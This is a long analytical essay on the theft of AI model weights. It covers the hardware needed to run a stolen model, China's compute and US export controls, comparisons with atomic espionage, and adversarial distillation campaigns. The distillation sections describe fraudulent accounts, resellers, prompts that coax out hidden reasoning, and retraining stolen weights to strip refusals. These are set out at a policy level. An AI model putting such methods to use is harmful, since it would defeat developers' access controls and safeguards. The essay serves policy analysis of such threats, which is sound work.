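DeepSeek has published figures on how much hardware it uses to run its models. On one day in February 2025, it served V3 and R1 to all its customers from an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The servers produced 168 billion output tokens, or about 8,600 per second each. DeepSeek wrote its own software to do this, but someone who stole a model might not have to. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, reported even higher speeds on 96 H100s, though they tested it with uniform prompts, which are easier to handle than real customers' requests.

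The estimates below assume that each copy writes 20 tokens, or about 15 words, per second, which is close to the speed DeepSeek reported. They use three figures for how much one server can produce:

- **Fast: 8,500 tokens per second.** The thief does as well as DeepSeek, even though the stolen model is about one and a half times as big. This is possible because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token.
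- **Middle: 2,500.** DeepSeek's figure falls to about 5,500 if speed drops in proportion to the model's size. Halving that again allows for longer tasks and clumsier software, and rounding down gives 2,500.
- **Slow: 500.** Each server works alone with its 24 copies.

| Use | Tokens per second | Servers (fast) | Servers (middle) | Servers (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies working nonstop | 200,000 | 24 | 80 | 400 |
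| One million copies working nonstop | 20 million | 2,400 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 million people asking questions | 23 million | 2,700 | 9,300 | 46,000 |
| 100 million workers with a copy each | 2 billion | 235,000 | 800,000 | 4 million |

The third row assumes that each person gets 10,000 tokens of answers a day and that the busiest hour has twice the average traffic. These assumptions seem about right, since DeepSeek had tens of millions of users when it ran on 227 servers. The last row assumes that each worker's copy writes continuously through the working day, so the servers have to run all the copies at once.

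Ten thousand copies would be enough for a large hacking operation or a big research laboratory, and running them takes between 190 and 3,200 chips. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, $2 per chip per hour, the middle case of 640 chips costs $1,280 an hour, or about 13 cents per copy. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 80 servers required need about 0.8 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary data centre can easily supply. Almost any government and many companies could set this up within weeks.

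A question-and-answer service for a whole country takes roughly 22,000 to 370,000 chips. A few large states and companies have that many, but a small country would have to rent them or do without.

Giving every worker a copy is much harder, because it would take between 1.9 million and 32 million H200 chips, with a middle case of 6.4 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s. An H200 counts as roughly one H100 on this measure, so the middle case would use nearly a third of that total. It would also need about 8 gigawatts of electricity before cooling, the output of about eight large nuclear reactors.

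A thief may not need new chips for every use, though. A company that already runs its own model for 100 million customers can run a stolen one on the same machines and quickly improve its service, provided the stolen model does not need much more compute per answer. These limits also loosen over time as the world's supply of chips grows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

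### How much compute China has

If the thief is China, it has many chips, but far fewer than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other ways of counting give different ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to one. That leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI, puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one.

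What matters for a stolen model is how much compute Chinese companies can actually use, however they came by it. ChinaTalk's estimate includes everything, and comes to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally | 460,000 |
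| Smuggled | 452,000 |

The rented and smuggled figures are mostly informed guesses. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate comes from a simulation, and a single news story about a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of chips raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

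The total probably understates what China could do with a stolen model. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are weak at the arithmetic that training requires and so count as only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, which is mostly what inference needs, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million. That would still be too few to give 100 million workers a copy each in the middle case, but it would cover everything else in the table of uses with millions of chips to spare.

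China cannot close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of US output. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

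### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that only just complied with the rules, and the government then tightened the rules to cover them, first the H800 in 2023 and then the H20 in 2025.

President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made this official in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and now considers licences for the H200 case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers can get no more than half as many H200s as American customers, and a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell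 and Rubin chips remain banned.

China was slow to take up the offer. In April the Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any of the chips, according to Lohn (2026), *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing has accepted shortages to build up its own industry. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

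The day before that announcement, the Bureau also restricted chip rentals. Chinese companies had been free to use banned chips in data centres abroad, particularly in Malaysia. Under the new rule, foreign data centres need a licence to lease significant amounts of this computing power to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have until February to get one or drop the customers. They also have to identify their end users, and exporters need extra licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 per cent.

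If both estimates are right, almost half of China's compute came from sources the United States is now trying to shut off. It is uncertain whether it can. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, though the government expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. According to an indictment, an officer checking on Nvidia servers at a warehouse in Southeast Asia found dummies with the real servers' stickers on them. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking at data centres in the United States and Europe, through local firms with no obvious ties to China. The article, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, adds that the companies would struggle to find enough chips in one place to train a new model.

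Smuggled and rented chips have already helped train Chinese models. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers used banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

### Is compute the new uranium?

Supporters of export controls have good reasons for comparing chips with uranium. Both are physical and expensive, and a few suppliers control the best of each. In one way, chips are easier to control. The Soviets could search for more uranium, but the machines that print the most advanced chips come only from ASML, a Dutch company. The American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. However, China spent $38 billion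 on less advanced equipment from the main foreign suppliers in 2024, so it may eventually develop its own.

Chips also go out of date. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a country that has made enough for its bombs can keep using it for decades. An AI developer has to keep buying chips, because each generation is much faster than the last. Controls on chips that fail for two years can therefore still be useful in the third, while the ore purchases lost most of their usefulness once the Soviets had a working reactor and enough uranium to run it.

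But most of the differences make chips harder to control. In 1945 nobody had bomb-grade uranium except to make bombs, and a government that wanted some had to build a plant to make it. Companies make AI chips for ordinary customers, and millions are already in use. The difference between a banned chip and a permitted one can also be small. Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards this year for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells these cards mainly for gaming and design, and they fall just below the limits in the rules.

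People can also rent chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. The Soviet Union could not have rented the Hanford plant to make its plutonium. The engineers were working on their own model, but a thief could also carry stolen weights to rented machines in a country where nobody checks.

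The same chip can also switch within hours from running an online shop to training an AI model. The November rule exempts commercial uses such as social media, but companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both run large commercial services and develop advanced models. An inspector who finds the chips where they should be still has to work out what they are being used for. Inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear power, since reactors that produce electricity also produce plutonium, but bomb-grade material has very few peaceful uses.

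The most important difference for a leak is that a bomb requires a minimum amount of material. A country with half the plutonium it needs has no bomb, so the Americans could hope that a shortage would keep the Soviet Union from having one. A model has a much lower minimum, which is enough memory to hold the weights. Above that, having fewer chips only reduces the number of copies a country can run. A country with 1 per cent of America's compute would benefit far less from a stolen model than America does, but it could still run thousands of copies of the same quality. Export controls can limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model but probably can't keep a determined state from using it.

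### What the weights save

Controls on chips are much better at preventing a country from training a model than from running one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that preventing training is their real purpose. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts quoted in the paper think a leading model could take millions by 2030. Running 10,000 copies of a model takes 640 chips in the middle estimate.

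Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to train the model, and so does not need the chips for that training, which the controls are meant to withhold. Distillation also saves compute, but the copier still has to train a model.

The saving is worth more to China because of the chips it has. Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia chips to train their best models, especially in the early stages, but they have more choice of chips for running models. The Select Committee found that they trained on American chips abroad and used domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in praising Chinese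 chips, but the committee has no such interest, and its finding is consistent with Chen's claim.

Stolen weights would help China in a similar way to how the implosion design helped the Soviets. The Soviets lacked enriched uranium but could make plutonium, and the design let them build a bomb with it. China lacks chips for training but has many that can run a finished model, so stolen weights would let it run a model it could not have trained.

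A stolen American model might not run well on Chinese chips at first. The inference program vLLM has a version for Huawei's chips that supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but DeepSeek published that model and wanted people to use it. Whoever stole a secret model would have to adapt it themselves, which could take months if its architecture were unusual. They could avoid this by running it on the Nvidia chips that China already has.

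The saving would also shrink if China learned to train leading models on its own chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If V5 matches the best American models, stolen weights would still save China money and time, but they would no longer give it a capability that export controls had kept out of reach. China would still be limited by the number of chips Huawei can make.

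For now, stricter chip controls increase the incentive to steal model weights. A Chinese company that can rent 30,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia has a fair chance of training a good model itself. If it loses access to those chips, it has more reason to want another company's weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on closed model weights as well as chips (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Hogan Lovells, 2026). Thieves would have ignored the rule, but it would have limited where companies could keep copies of their weights abroad, which matters because each copy gives thieves another place to steal from.

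## How long a leaked secret keeps its value

An old bomb can still destroy a city. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful as the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. By then Soviet designers had improved on their copy of the Nagasaki bomb, but even the copy would have killed tens of thousands of people in a large city, and American advances did not make it less deadly. The stolen design gave the Soviet Union a deterrent that lasted for years, as long as it had planes that could reach a target.

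Bomb designs also keep their value. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, it handed over drawings that inspectors traced to a Chinese bomb of the 1960s. Libya had bought them decades later from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer.

A stolen AI model doesn't wear out either, and would give the same answers in ten years as on the day of the theft. But it gives its owner an advantage only while other people lack anything as good. When Meta's LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, outsiders got a model that few of them could otherwise have had. The leak saved them about four and a half months, because on 18 July Meta published Llama 2, a better model that almost anyone could use for free.

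### How far behind the followers are

No model stays in the lead for long. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first in early September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first by the end of the month. Claude Fable 5.2 led in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic made three of those four models, so a company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models.

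A thief cares more about how long the followers take to catch up. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures this for open-weight models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, explains the method. For each model, he counts the days between the release of its weights and the release of an earlier, publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. He uses one fixed version of an index because the usual indexes change too often to compare models from different years.

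On this measure, open-weight models mostly trail by two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 and matched its score. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These gaps are smallest on release day, though. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its gap had grown to 93 days.

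Other estimates compare countries, and most are longer. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well, across dozens of tests, as American models did six and a half months earlier. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. These figures may not be independent, since writers on the subject often rely on the same few indexes.

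| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-weight models on release day with public closed models | 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models with the best models, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | China's best models with American ones | 6.5 months |
| Just Security | The same, averaged since 2023 | About 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models after recent American restrictions | Up to 9 months |
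| ChinaTalk | Chinese models if they could not follow closely | 13 to 14 months |

The nine-month figure is partly a forecast, based on the assumption that the new limits on chip rental and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese companies down. Zhipu (Z.AI) has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips.

Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 per cent. But percentages depend heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, a gap of 28 per cent. On the older index that Raschka uses, they score 337 and 368, a gap of 8 per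 cent. Neither percentage measures how many months Moonshot needs to catch up.

The estimates in months have weaknesses too. A developer can train a model to score well on popular tests, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use. The estimates also mostly compare public models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released.

### What a theft saves

A leak saves the recipient, at most, the time until it would have matched the stolen model anyway. Suppose an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, and a Chinese developer would match it six and a half months later. If the developer steals the weights on the day of release and needs a month to get them running well, the theft saves it five and a half months. If it steals them three months after release and still needs a month, the theft saves two and a half.

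A theft saves more time if the company holds the model back. If the company uses the model internally for three months before release, and the thief takes the file on the day training ends, the theft saves eight and a half months. If the company waits six months, the theft saves eleven and a half. These figures depend on the assumption that, without the theft, the Chinese developer would start catching up only when it could see and use the model, which is roughly true if it relies on copying.

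Stealing a model that is released at once would save, even in the best case, well under the two or three years that Holloway credits to the atomic spies. But how soon China would catch up without theft depends on the help it gets from American models, so cutting off that help would make theft more valuable. If the United States did so and the gap grew to ChinaTalk's 13 or 14 months, the same first-day theft would save about a year, which is the low end of OSTI's estimate for the atomic spies.

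To keep up, a thief also needs the next model, which a spy with continuing access to the weights could supply. In the example above, a thief who got every new model on the day it was finished would stay about one month behind instead of six and a half months.

A terrorist group that could never train a model can still wait for somebody to publish one. If open-weight models keep following closed ones within a few months, stealing a model would save the group only those months. However, most of the companies that publish their best models are Chinese, and they could stop. Beijing might tell them to, particularly if the models became useful for making weapons.

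### Copying a model by asking it questions

Most of the help China gets from American models involves no stolen files. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how this works. CNAS uses the term for cases where a foreign adversary distils a model by getting around its developer's restrictions. Many developers distil their own models legitimately, usually to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

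American developers bar users in China, so a Chinese company must first find a way to access their models. It can buy access from "transfer stations", resellers that route requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. The busiest reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. Another network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with its customers' ordinary questions, which made the distillation hard to spot.

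The company then writes questions aimed at the skills it wants, such as programming or using software tools, and records the model's answers. It also wants the model's reasoning steps, because a new model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. American developers often hide these steps, but a cleverly written question can sometimes get a model to output them.

Next, the company trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can mix them into the text used in the main phase of training, or use them in the shorter phase that refines the model. It can also use the American model to find errors and duplicates in its other training data.

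Finally, the company can have the American model grade its own model's attempts at hard problems, then use training to strengthen whatever led to good grades. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether somebody has converted a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking it. Just Security, citing Anthropic, reports that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

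When a better American model comes out, the process starts again. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was distilling an older one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these messages contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to refine R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, not larger "by orders of magnitude" as CNAS says. Splitting the total evenly among the three companies is also misleading, because MiniMax alone accounted for more than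 13 million of the messages.

The largest reported campaign is Alibaba's. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says the company exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, or about 1.7 million a day. Some of these messages may have been ordinary work, since Chinese programmers also pay for unauthorized access to Claude.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government first formally accused China of stealing AI secrets in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told federal agencies that mostly China-based groups were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reported such campaigns in February.

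On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

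The agencies also listed which models each company had copied and which skills it wanted. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had distilled.

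The lists make the accusations more specific, but some details don't fit. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the period they give still ends before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any restriction to learn from it.

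These errors don't show that the main accusation is false. Three American companies, which can see the accounts and the questions, had already described similar campaigns. But they have a commercial interest in blaming distillation for their rivals' success, and the public can't inspect their records. Chen and Li (2026) objected in the state newspaper Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

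Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply, reported in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry called the accusations groundless and spent most of its statement accusing the United States of double standards and of trying to monopolize AI. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It said that American companies' own published reports showed they had distilled Chinese models extensively, and that their terms of use contained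 unfair geographic restrictions. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

The charge of double standards has some force. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. American developers also trained on text from the internet, often without permission. But Chinese companies publish the models that American developers distil, whereas Chinese developers are accused of using thousands of fake accounts to reach models that American companies had closed to them.

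### How much distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China would be about 13 months behind if only compute mattered, twice the observed gap.

Two growth rates in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), roughly reproduce these numbers. Developers use about five times as much compute each year to train leading models, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China and both sides improve at this rate, China reaches the present American level in just over a year. Four times as many chips would save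 China about six months, half of that time, because four times four is sixteen. The agreement is not strong evidence for the numbers, because the Institute may have used similar growth rates.

ChinaTalk also estimates that China gains about half a year or more from following the United States closely, but it attributes this gain to everything a follower can do. Chinese developers can copy methods that others have shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, read American researchers' posts and hear their gossip. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and includes stolen secrets in it. If these other kinds of help matter at all, distillation alone probably closes less than half the gap.

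CNAS thinks nobody can measure the effect of distillation precisely. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and the second run alone could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing models from outside doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at unfamiliar abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from the answers of American models. But their developers may have focused on programming because customers pay for it.

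CNAS instead argues from the companies' behaviour that distillation is worthwhile, since companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise put so much effort into it. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has also said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps, but much weaker evidence of how much, because distillation costs the companies little and even a small gain would justify it.

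### What distillation cannot copy

Distillation removes much of the reason to steal a model that the public can already use. A Chinese developer can get a large part of the model's abilities within months, without recruiting a spy or breaking into a data centre. The developer also trains the resulting model itself and can adapt it to its own chips. The legal risk is lower too, because although using fake accounts may be a crime, it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, according to Just Security.

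But a company can distil a model only if it can ask the model questions. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, only to members of the Project Glasswing programme. Engadget reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable to give the public some of the same abilities. Moonshot allegedly copied Fable. Anyone outside the programme who wanted Mythos itself would have to steal its weights, get hold of a member's access or build something equivalent. Theft might still save only months, because 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equally good model within that time.

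Distillation can also miss abilities that a public model has been trained not to use. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, for example, someone who collects its answers would get mostly refusals. Someone with the weights could try to remove the refusals with a little extra training. But a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards, so the copy isn't necessarily safe just because the original refuses some questions.

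American companies can also make their models' answers less useful to distillers, a defense that doesn't work against a thief who has the weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to alter their responses to suspected distillers, or to send the distillers' questions to a weaker model without telling them. Chinese developers have built systems to check the quality of the answers they collect. Their position is a little like that of Kurchatov, who also had to use information that his source might have doctored.

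These defences seem to be getting better. Anthropic described stronger measures against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having trouble because American models now hide more of their reasoning. If this continues, Chinese developers will have more to gain from stealing the weights.

Distillation also takes chips, because the developer still has to train a model on the answers. A state with enough chips to run a model but not to train one would get almost nothing from distilling it and a great deal from stealing it.

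The two methods can also work together. Someone who stole a model could generate as many answers from it as their chips allowed, with all of its reasoning visible and no accounts to lose, and then train a new model on those answers. For a state like China, this might be the most valuable use of stolen weights, because the new model would be its own.

### Stolen methods last longer than stolen models

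Algorithmic insights don't go out of date as quickly as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give a thief something to use at once, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A developer that had stolen the method before its inventors published it could have used it to make all of its later models more useful.

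From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is an eightfold reduction over two years. A company that kept two years of such improvements secret could therefore train an equally capable model with an eighth of the chips a rival would need. A spy who passed the improvements to that rival would eliminate the advantage.

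If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it doubles about every three months. An insight that halves the compute needed for training is then worth roughly three months to a developer short of chips, compared with five and a half months for stealing a newly released model. But the developer benefits again with each new model until others discover the idea or somebody publishes it. The RAND team did not try to estimate the value of particular insights, and many save far less than half the compute.

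Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor finds the same thing, while others stay useful for years. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has been in use since Google researchers published it in 2017. If Google had kept it secret and someone had stolen it, the thief might have benefited for years, or only until another laboratory developed something similar.

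Insights are also useful to fewer people than weights are. Anybody who can run the weights can use them, but a training method is worth little to a government without chips, data and engineers, though it could sell the method to someone who has them. The exceptions are methods for improving a finished model, such as cheap ways of adapting it or better software for connecting it to tools. Small teams could apply these to a model they had downloaded for free.

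Leaked weights also reveal some of the insights behind them, such as parts of the architecture, but they don't include the training data, the order in which the model was trained on it, or the experiments that failed.

### If progress comes from scale

How much a spy can achieve also depends on where progress in AI comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers already have methods good enough to produce extremely capable AI, and mainly need to train larger models with more compute. If that is right, there may be no short secret in AI like implosion. A spy could pass on every idea a company has, and the recipient would still lack the chips to use them.

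If progress depends instead on a few breakthroughs that are easy to explain, spying could matter a great deal, because one conversation might give a rival what a company had spent years looking for. Nuclear history supports this, since Hall could describe implosion on paper, but the Soviet Union had to build its own enrichment plants.

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis accept that large training runs also need a lot of careful engineering. The atomic spies passed on thousands of pages about machinery and factories, so a modern spy might help with the engineering too. Some know-how is harder to steal, particularly researchers' judgement about which ideas are worth trying. This weakens the argument a little, but a rival would still need the compute.

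The argument fails for finished weights. If compute matters most, most of a company's advantage is in its weights, and someone who steals them doesn't need the chips that trained them. As progress depends more on scale, a stolen model therefore becomes more valuable to a rival, even though stolen ideas become less useful.

The growth rates in the RAND study suggest that both matter. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms makes up about 40 per cent of the total fifteenfold gain, and more compute makes up the rest. The split is rough, since the algorithmic rate comes from models up to 2023, and researchers often need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work. If the split is approximately right, stolen ideas would help a rival a good deal, but protecting the ideas would still leave most of the gains exposed to anyone who could take the weights.

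Scale also makes stolen weights go out of date faster. A company that trains with five times as much compute each year will soon have a much better model than the one it lost, and a thief with few chips can't build on the stolen model to keep up. Such a thief would gain the most on the first day, then fall behind again about as fast as the company adds chips.

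## How far one leaker could shift the balance of power

The effect of a leak depends on how much better the leaked technology is than what the recipient already has, how widely the recipient can use it, and how soon the recipient would have had something as good anyway. For stolen weights, we can combine these factors with simple arithmetic.

Suppose AI improves at a steady pace, and on the day a rival gets a stolen model running, that model is L months ahead of the rival's own. The rival's own models keep improving, so after t months the lead has shrunk to L − t, and after L months it is gone. Adding up the lead over those L months gives L²/2. Multiplying by N, the number of copies the rival can run, gives N × L²/2 as a rough measure of the leak's effect.

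A rival that is twice as far behind gains twice as much on the first day and keeps the advantage for twice as long, so the theft is worth four times as much. In the earlier example, a thief who took a model on its release day gained five and a half months, and one who took a model the company had held back for three months gained eight and a half, which makes the second theft worth about 2.4 times as much as the first. A spy who handed over every new model for a year would keep the advantage at about five and a half months, which is worth more than four single release-day thefts.

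The effect of a leaked bomb design grows in proportion to the time it saves, not the square of that time, because a state either has a bomb or doesn't, and an old bomb remains useful.

The measure is crude. It counts the thousandth copy as much as the first and assumes the stolen model doesn't speed up the rival's own research. It also leaves out the company whose weights were stolen, which still has them and probably has more chips than the rival. The cases below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

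| Case | Lead erased | Scale | How the effect fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Hall | About one to three years | One bomb at first | Lasts until the Soviets would have had their own bomb |
| Weights to a rival months behind | About 5 to 12 months | Up to millions of copies | Gone within a year |
| Weights to a state or group with no AI programme | The gap to the best free model | Often thousands of copies or fewer | Gone when a free model catches up |
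| Weights published to everyone | The same gap, for everyone at once | Every suitable chip in the world | Some dangers never fade |
| Weights of a model that can do AI research | The lead, plus any research it speeds up | Depends on chips for experiments | Might not fade |

### Fuchs and Hall

No single spy was responsible for all the time the Soviet Union saved. In March 1945 the KGB's New York station wrote to Moscow that it had five agents working on the bomb, including Fuchs and Hall, and that they could not provide all the information the country needed. The station wanted at least as much good material on the bomb as it was getting on aviation and radar (notes from KGB files in Vassiliev 2007, *Yellow Notebook No.1*).

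Hall's information also came in pieces. When he first met a Soviet contact in October 1944, he described the bomb as "a kind of cannon", which was the gun-type design. The Soviets had no enriched uranium for such a bomb. The following spring Saville Sax, his old Harvard roommate, copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink. The officer who developed the page could not read some of the words.

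Fuchs probably saved the Soviets more time than anyone else, but even with his help they had only one bomb after four years of work. Someone who received a model's weights could run thousands of copies within weeks.

### A rival that is months behind

China is the obvious example of a rival that could use a stolen model straight away. In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn said that China had little reason to steal AI until recently, but that AI's advances in cybersecurity were changing this. In 2025, a system from the company XBOW topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human competitor. Lohn said China would have to steal Anthropic's Claude Mythos to learn what it can do, because outsiders cannot try it.

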